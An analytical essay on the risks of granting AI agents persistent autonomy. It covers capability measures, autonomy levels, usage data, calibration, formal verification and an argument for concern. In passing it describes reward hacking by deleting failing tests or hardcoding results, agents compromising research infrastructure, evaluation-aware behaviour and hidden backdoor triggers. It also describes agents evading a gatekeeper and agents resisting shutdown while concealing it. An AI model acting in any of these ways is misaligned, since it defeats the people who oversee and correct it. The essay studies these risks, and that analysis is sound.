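# Granting AI systems persistent autonomy without reliable understanding of their behaviour: risks and evidence

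## AI agents and what it means to let them act persistently

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and taking actions towards a goal. A chatbot writes an answer and stops, but the same model with access to files, a web browser and a way to run programs can act, look at the result and act again, sometimes for hours. Software development is currently by far the largest use of agents, though companies also use them to answer customers, gather research and occasionally move money.

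People increasingly let AI agents work without approving each step. This saves a great deal of time, but it also means authorising an agent's actions before anyone has seen them, when even its developers cannot fully predict or explain its behaviour. The risk depends partly on what the agent is allowed to access or change, and partly on how well the people responsible understand what it will do.

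### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a trained model, nearly always a large language model. Developers adjust the billions of numbers in a network until it predicts text well, then train it further to make it useful as an assistant. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called a scaffold, makes it an agent. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools and a format for calling them, runs any call in the model's output, adds the result to the text, and feeds everything back in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

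Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why some invoices come out a cent too high, and to fix it. The request becomes the first entry in the transcript, which records the run's messages, reasoning, actions and results. On the first pass through the loop, the model writes that rounding is a likely cause, so it should start with the billing code. The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought. The model then writes a call to a tool that lists files, and the scaffold runs it. On the second pass the model opens the billing file, and on the third it runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as intended. Two tests fail, so the model changes a line and runs them again.

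A supervisor who wants to know why the agent changed that line would naturally read its chain of thought, but the reason stated there may not be the real one. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely a model's stated reasoning matches what caused its behaviour.

Models learn to work this way largely through reinforcement learning. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make the behaviour that scored well more likely. The method works best where a program can check the answer, which is why it has driven gains in coding and mathematics in particular, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the score is a stand-in for what the developers want. If it depends on the tests passing, a model can earn it by fixing the invoice code properly, but also by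 deleting the failing test or adding a line that returns the right total for the one invoice in the test and still overcharges every other customer by a cent. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It is one way a model can become misaligned, which means that it tends to act against what its developers or users intend. Neither term covers honest mistakes, such as a rounding error.

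By now the transcript holds dozens of files and pages of test output, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long run approaches this limit, many scaffolds use context compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and the run continues from the summary instead of the full text. Without something like this, an agent could not work through the night. But the summary loses detail. If the developer wrote at the start that last year's invoices were off limits, and the summary leaves this out, the model continues without the instruction. Some agents also keep a longer memory, typically notes in files that later runs read.

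A person or another model may monitor an agent as it works. The developer might read each command before allowing it, or a second model might read the transcript as it grows and halt the run at signs of trouble. Some monitors cover only the agent's actions, while others also cover its reasoning. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and in September it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had extended its monitoring coverage.

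### Four things that "autonomy" runs together

Persistent autonomy is standing permission to act over many steps or a long time without human approval of each action. Discussions of "autonomous AI" tend to conflate four things that should be kept separate: what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do, how long it acts, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

Capability is what an agent can do if allowed to try. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each agent that relates the chance of success to the human time. In the standard version,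 the log-odds of success are a − b log t, where t is the human time, and they fall as t rises. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is t = e^(a/b).

According to METR, the time horizon measures task difficulty, though many people misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also does not imply a 50% chance of success on every task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

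Time horizons have grown quickly, and measurements of them have become less reliable as they grew. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that capabilities were still improving exponentially in some areas, but that models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. For example,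 METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

Permission is what someone lets the agent do, and the model's capability does not determine it. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action. The user can turn this off without changing the model. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) similarly argues that autonomy comes from how people configure the system, while its tools determine its "action space", the set of things it can do in the world.

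The duration of an agent's autonomy should be measured in steps as well as hours. If a developer approves each of an agent's three hundred commands over a working day, the developer has granted it no persistent autonomy. A developer who goes for coffee while an agent carries out forty commands has granted it a little.

Reversibility determines how serious a mistake is, though it is not part of the definition. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer, and a cryptocurrency transfer is close to final. A change that is easy to undo tonight may also be very hard to undo in a month, once other people have built on it. Persistence can therefore make reversible actions irreversible in practice, by delaying when somebody notices them.

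### Five levels, by what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it in five levels by the role left to the user. The paper takes one agent and one request, a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels to show that designers can change an agent's autonomy without changing the model.

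| Level | The user's role | How the work on the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide up a shared plan. The user can edit the agent's work or take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
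| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone. It contacts the user when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Persistent autonomy begins somewhere in level 3, where an agent may work for a long time between consultations, and includes all of levels 4 and 5. The scheme grades agents by their design and doesn't measure how closely users supervise them. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is in effect an observer, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. The levels also don't account for stakes. An agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background all day would rate as highly autonomous, though it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

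In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues read the code that runs an agent and score it for both impact and oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that code alone cannot capture how user and agent interact. They propose having a person stand by while the agent attempts a set of tasks, offering no help at first and then adding it step by step until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. This seems to make the level depend on capability after all, since a stronger model would need less help and so earn a higher level under an identical design.

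### Five cases

The definition should separate easy cases from hard ones. A thermostat acts for years on standing permission, without anyone approving each action. It also counts as an agent under Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. But it contains no model that chooses among actions, and its owner can state its whole behaviour in one sentence: below 19 degrees, turn the heating on.

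An aircraft autopilot acts persistently, adjusting the controls for hours without a pilot approving each change, but engineers understand in detail what it will do. It is a complicated system, and mistakes with it can kill. Engineers wrote its control rules and tested them for a defined range of conditions, and two trained pilots sit at the controls and can disconnect it.

A scheduled script, such as one that deletes old backups at two every morning, is risky because nobody watches it and it can permanently destroy data, as badly written scripts do. But a programmer can read the script beforehand and see every command it could issue.

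That is no longer possible with the coding agent that works on the invoice problem overnight. The developer knows the goal and perhaps the list of tools, but can't know the commands in advance, because the model writes them as it works and each depends on the results of earlier ones. This is persistent autonomy in the sense used here, even if the run lasts only eight hours and every change can be reversed in the morning.

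An agent with lasting memory and its own email account has much more persistent autonomy than the invoice agent. Its permission to act continues after a task ends. What it does next month may depend on a note it saved today, which its owner may never have read. Strangers can write to it, and their messages enter the transcript just as the owner's do. It cannot take back a reply once it has sent it. Such an agent could run on the same model and be no more capable, because the difference lies entirely in what its owner has set up.

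Automated systems have long acted for extended periods without approval, mostly without harm. AI agents are new in that a trained model decides the sequence of actions as it goes, so there is no sequence written in advance for anyone to check.

### How much autonomy people grant now

Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 give the most detailed picture of ordinary use. Its researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were growing more willing to let the agent run, and that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The first inference is reasonable, though changes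 in the mix of users and tasks make it less certain. The second is based on task success, but an agent can succeed at a task and still do something unwelcome along the way.

People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but the numbers would look much the same if experienced users simply took on harder jobs, as Anthropic acknowledges, and they don't measure how many bad actions users missed. Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks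 as on the simplest.

Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models, but it could see only individual calls. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex work (67% of calls) than on simple work (87%). Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rate is probably lower. The irreversible share is small but not negligible for an agent that runs all night. An agent making 500 calls would take about four irreversible actions if they were spread evenly, which they surely aren't. One cluster of calls came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit on their own, with high autonomy scores and a risk score of only 2.2 out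 of 10. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

These figures are nearly a year old, and use has grown since. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Agents can also affect more than they used to. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting, and 14 experts, who each checked a hundred tools, agreed with 81% of the labels. Tools that change something in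 the world, by editing a file or sending a message, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are the hardest to restrict, because the same mouse click can submit a form or download malware. The number of packages with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are weaker evidence than actual use, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the tool packages. Stein could not see whether an agent ever called the tools, and 90% of the downloads were of software-development packages. A survey that Stein cites also suggests more caution than the trend does: 68% of those deploying agents let them take only a few steps, typically ten at most, before a person stepped in.

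AI laboratories have gone much further than this with their own research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. People were still involved in much of this work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

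Agents' reliance on human help is shrinking. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the main estimates from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers now use as much as $23,000 worth of agent work in a day. Agents still fail or need help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks, and they also act unsupervised for part of each of those attempts.

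How much all this speeds up AI research is harder to establish. METR had unusual access to Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company's progress on its own benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thought that AI probably drove much of the gain, but it lacked decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors.

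## What a reliable understanding of an AI system would be

Reliable understanding of an AI system means a picture of it accurate enough to predict or detect its important behaviour in the conditions where it will act. In everyday use, "understanding" has a looser meaning. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most brought up predictability without prompting. A developer may also want to know why an agent changed a line of code, what it is doing now, or what it could not do even if it tried.

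### Four kinds of understanding

Predicting a system means knowing beforehand what it will do, or at least what the outcome will be. This doesn't require knowing how the system works. A developer who has given an agent two hundred billing bugs may know that it handles rounding well and dates badly, while knowing nothing about neural networks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that if a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have predicted the failure. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so passengers can check the route or the weather and decide whether to go. The two least predictable systems fail in no simple pattern, so passengers have little more than the average to guide them.

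Explaining a system means knowing what causes its behaviour. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere very well but still can't forecast the weather on a given day two months ahead. Investigators might likewise establish exactly why an agent deleted a database without knowing when it will next do something similar. Explanation is most valuable in new situations, where past experience is little guide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which the paper credits to a deeper theory of civil engineering. Better materials presumably helped too, but engineers need a theory, not just a list of old bridges, to work out what load a new design will bear.

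A person can also know what a system is doing now without being able to explain or predict its behaviour. For example, a developer who reads an agent's commands as they appear often doesn't know why the agent issued them or what it will do next.

Finally, people may be able to prove limits on what a system can do. If the invoice agent runs on a computer with no network connection, it cannot email customers, whatever happens inside the model. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that tests each of a model's outputs against a rule and replaces any that fail with a harmless dummy output. Everything that gets through satisfies the rule, even if nobody can predict or explain a single output. By contrast, most people who trust a guide dog can predict its behaviour well without being able to prove anything about it.

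The kind of understanding that matters depends on the decision. Before a run, the developer has only predictions and proven limits. Monitoring helps if someone can intervene before the damage is done, but an email that takes a second to send leaves no time for that. Explanations of the system's behaviour mostly come afterwards.

### What makes an understanding reliable

An understanding of an AI system can be wrong. To be reliable, it should be calibrated, hold under the conditions in which the system is used, cover rare but severe behaviour, and stay accurate even when the system's outputs are misleading.

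A forecaster is calibrated if events given a certain probability happen about that often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example that 80% confidence should mean 80% success. Suppose the developer forecasts how likely the agent is to succeed at each of 100 jobs:

| Forecast | Jobs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
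| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The developer is right about the jobs that looked hardest and too optimistic about the rest. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between forecast and success rate, weighted by the number of jobs: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score zero, but so would someone who forecast 65% for every job, because 65 of the 100 succeeded. Identical forecasts would not help anyone choose which jobs to check. That requires telling likely successes from likely failures, a separate skill that researchers call discrimination.

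Agents were poor at supplying these forecasts themselves in one study. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 coding tasks, then asked other agents built on the same models to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, against a true rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. The reviewers were also poor at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Given one success and one failure, GPT's reviewers would rate the success higher about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct, and rescaling GPT's estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but rescaling does not make the estimates any better at distinguishing correct work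 from incorrect work.

Other results are somewhat better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, but describes their confidence as useful for ranking cases. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on more open-ended assistant tasks. I expect self-reported confidence to keep improving, but in the end the person granting the permission is the one who needs to be well calibrated.

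An understanding also has to hold in the conditions where the agent will work. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. That suggests a low failure rate, but only in similar traffic, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Even small changes can affect how agents perform. Rabanser and colleagues found that models coped well with simulated tool failures, yet many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

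Averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent behaves well on 999 nights out of 1,000 and wipes the customer database on the other. A developer who believes it will never do this is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would barely change a calibration score. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score and report it separately. Testing may also miss such an event because too few tests are run.

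The last requirement is that the understanding should remain accurate even when the system's outputs are misleading, which can happen without deceit. In one task studied by Kaddour and colleagues, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any code was written, the forecasting agent gave it a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After reading a plausible-looking patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Deliberate deception would be even harder to catch. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system could detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and that a malicious developer could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A developer who learns what the agent did only from its own morning summary does not reliably understand it, even if every summary so far has been true.

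### Medicines, employees, dogs, aircraft and chess engines

People trust many things they understand only partly. Whether it is fair to require a fuller understanding of AI agents depends on what supports the trust in each case.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked, and nobody fully knows how lithium steadies mood. Trials make up for much of this ignorance by comparing patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, at a stated dose for a stated condition. Doctors also report side effects after approval. These checks sometimes fail. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

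Evaluations are the closest equivalent to clinical trials for AI agents, but they support weaker conclusions. Developers replace models every few months and users change the tools around them, so the system in use may differ from the one evaluated, whereas a drug on sale contains the same molecule that was tested. An agent with a web browser also has no equivalent of the stated dose and condition for which a drug is tested. Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently.

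Managers can't inspect their employees' minds, so they rely on references and past work. They also know roughly what tempts or frightens people, because they are people themselves. AI agents learned from human writing and sound like us, which invites the same assumptions, but they don't always behave like a person with the same skills. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions, agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, whereas a bookkeeper who can reconcile an account one day can usually do it the next. A hidden fault in a model can also appear in every company that uses it, while a dishonest bookkeeper mostly affects one company.

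Employees can also be sued, sacked or jailed. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so liability has to fall on the people and companies behind it. This gives them a reason to be careful, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that liability applies where a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable harm. The less predictable the agent, the harder it may be to show that anyone should have foreseen what it did.

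Trust in a trained animal depends on selection, long practice and the animal's limited powers. Guide-dog schools reject many of the dogs they train, and handlers learn to recognise when a dog is tired or distracted. Even a badly behaved guide dog has no access to its owner's bank account. Owners can limit an AI agent in a similar way by restricting its tools, which is probably the most useful lesson from animals. But these restrictions also make the agent less useful, because much of its value comes from the access that makes it dangerous.

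Aircraft software has to meet a much higher standard. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically and targets one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer could demonstrate this before approval just by flying a plane. Engineers have to argue from the design, and certification lets outsiders check the argument.

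That argument relies partly on redundancy. If two components each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million. The same calculation may not hold for AI models that check each other's work, because their mistakes may not be independent. In 87% of cases, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed before the work began on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

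A chess engine shows that someone can predict a result without predicting the steps. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted every move, or they could have played as well as it did, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as people become more confident in an engine's strength, they become surer of the result and less sure of its next move.

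An objection in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* is that coins behave like this too, since nobody can predict a single toss but many tosses will come out close to half heads. That is true, but the coin's regularity comes from averaging over many tosses. A strong engine can be expected to win a single game, even from a position that is new to it, because it selects its moves to win.

The chess case gives only limited reassurance about agents. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion by which it chose its moves, whereas a language model gets whatever criterion it has from training. The steps are also harmless in chess, where any legal move is acceptable if it wins, but they matter a great deal with the invoice agent. Similarly, a developer may be quite sure that a strong agent will get the tests to pass and still not know whether it will fix the code or delete the failing test.

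### What Rice's theorem rules out

A proof that the agent will never do certain things would be better. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, limits how general such a proof method can be. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem applies to what a program does when it runs. Properties of its text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", are easy to check.

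The proof shows that such a checker could be used to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the customer database. For any program Q, we can write a new program that simulates Q in isolation, then deletes the database if the simulation finishes. The new program deletes the database if and only if Q stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q stops. Since no program can determine that for every Q, the checker cannot exist.

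The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that it does not show that particular cases are undecidable. A programmer can easily prove that a ten-line script never deletes anything. A gatekeeper can also accept only programs in a restricted form that makes checking possible, or require each program to come with its own proof. The Linux operating system does something like this with small extensions to its core. A verifier admits the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

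Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can confirm compliance for every safe program. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. If the rule is "every customer must eventually get an answer", no general method can confirm either compliance or violations.

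Such awkward programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs. Of those that could be classified, 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every violation. But an agent's programs aren't random, and a misaligned agent trying to get past the gatekeeper would have a reason to write awkward ones.

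If every program must stop after a fixed number of steps, a checker can in principle settle any question about what a program does within those steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take essentially as many steps as the limit allows. Melo and colleagues point out that one pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so someone could in theory test every possible input. With an input of only 300 bits, or about 40 characters, that would mean some 10^90 tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Putting the model in an open-ended agent loop can remove even this theoretical guarantee, but limiting the number of steps restores it.

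The effort of checking and the difficulty of deciding what to prove are probably bigger obstacles in practice to verifying real agents than Rice's theorem, since these agents run on finite computing resources.

### What a proof has to assume

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike tests, a proof covers every case in its scope, including cases nobody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee about an AI system needs three things: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

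Suppose the online shop lets its agent issue refunds. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that attaches a contract to each tool, stating what must be true before the agent uses it and what will be true afterwards. The contract might require that a refund never exceed the invoice, and a separate specification might require an identity check first. A verifier could then prove that a plan obeys both rules. But the contract describes a payment server that pays each refund once. If the payment company's server times out, tries again and pays the customer twice, the shop loses money even though the proof is still valid.

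Writing the specification is hard too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. In another study, 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The problem is easy to understand, since forbidding one bad action doesn't specify a good plan. But these numbers could change a lot, because the review rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very low in certainty.

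AI is making it much easier to prove things. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. It criticises a project that had an agent prove that small programs designed to crash software libraries never crash them. Such proofs are useful, but they are little evidence that a library does its job for everyone who uses it properly. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, so people will need to examine these especially carefully.

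Critics doubt that anyone can model the wider world well enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need unrealistically accurate data about starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for imperfect models by accepting probabilistic guarantees and models that deliberately overestimate what could happen. This is a fair reply when the overestimate is small enough to be useful, as it may be for a power controller or network software, but it helps much less if the model has to allow for almost anything.

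Narrower targets for formal verification are less disputed. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, though not as a replacement for other safety work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director proposed a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids.

A firewall of this kind could also restrict an agent on the internet. Its owner might be able to prove that it can contact only approved addresses, or that it cannot spend more than 200 euros a day from its account. Proving how it will behave within those limits is harder. A model of its environment would have to cover websites that change overnight, strangers who write to it and other companies' agents, some of which may be trying to manipulate it. And a proof that every email goes through the company's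 server does not show that what the agent writes to customers is true.

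## The argument for concern, and what would count for or against it

Most people who leave an agent running overnight have neither a proof of what it can't do nor a tested forecast of what it will do. That is dangerous only if several other things are also true. The argument for concern has five premises, and people who disagree about the conclusion are often disagreeing about different premises:

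1. People give AI agents authority to act without approval of each step.
2. People cannot reliably predict or follow the agents' behaviour where it matters.
3. Some of the behaviour that nobody foresaw is harmful.
4. People will fail to catch or reverse some of this harm in time.
5. The benefits do not justify that risk at the level of authority granted.

If all five hold for some agent, its owner has given it too much authority.

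Premises 1 to 4 are also true of delivery drivers. They work unsupervised, nobody can foresee all their accidents, and some accidents kill people, yet few would conclude that deliveries should stop. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 5, which has to be judged case by case. Premise 5 amounts to q(1 − c)L > B, where q is the added chance, compared with approving each step, that a run does unforeseen harm, c is the chance that someone catches and reverses the harm in time, L is the loss if nobody does, and B is the added benefit of not having to approve each step.

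Suppose the invoice agent saves its developer two hours a night, worth 100 euros. It does unforeseen harm once in 1,000 nightly runs, and someone catches 90% of this in time. If the most it can lose the shop is 200,000 euros, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × 200,000 = 20 euros a night, and the developer should let it run. If the agent has access to the live customer database, the possible loss might be 5 million euros and the expected loss 500 euros a night, so the developer shouldn't let it run. These figures are invented, and for real agents nobody has good estimates of how often they do unforeseen harm or how much of it someone would catch in time.

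### From Wiener's bottle factory to a non-agentic alternative

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made much of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The paper disputes the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener's counterexample was a draughts program that reviewed the record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

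Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that a machine could finish its task long before anyone worked out how it was doing it. Criticism would then come too late to change what the machine did. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working off-switch but lack the information to know when to press it.

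He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener mostly blamed the speed of machines, but this owner had months to step in and lacked only feedback, so an agent that works slowly for a long time can cause the same trouble. If people can't interfere once a machine has started, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He relied on premises 2, 3 and 4: understanding comes late, the purpose may be wrong, and nobody can undo the result. He assumed that machines would be given authority and did not try to weigh that decision against its benefits.

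In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tried to weigh the benefits of agent autonomy against its risks. They graded agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's answer. At higher levels the model can choose tools, and at the highest it can write and run new code. They then collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news, and judged how each level affects 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy rose with each level. Assistance and efficiency could improve too, but they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and preferred systems over which people keep some control. As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers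 reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

This version of the argument depends mainly on premises 1, 3 and 5. Its evidence consists of reasoned judgements, with no count of actual harms, and its central definition is hard to apply. The main text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", while the table of levels requires only that it write and run new code. The invoice agent does that all night, so it meets the table's definition, but whether it meets the main text's depends on whether the restrictions on its computer count as constraints. If the agent is fully autonomous, the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit looks hard to defend in late 2026, given how much work companies now hand to coding agents. The more modest claim, that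 risk rises as people give up control, doesn't depend on this definition.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers future agents that outperform people at almost everything, and proposes a mechanism for premises 2 and 3. Developers may specify a goal badly, for example by rewarding code that passes tests when they want code that works. Even with a well-specified goal, a model may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour throughout training and testing, so that the difference shows only later. The paper also argues that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that an agent weaker than its overseers has a reason to hide that it would resist. The owner of Wiener's factory is ignorant by accident, whereas this agent may be working to keep its overseers ignorant, which makes it harder to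 avoid premises 2 and 4 together.

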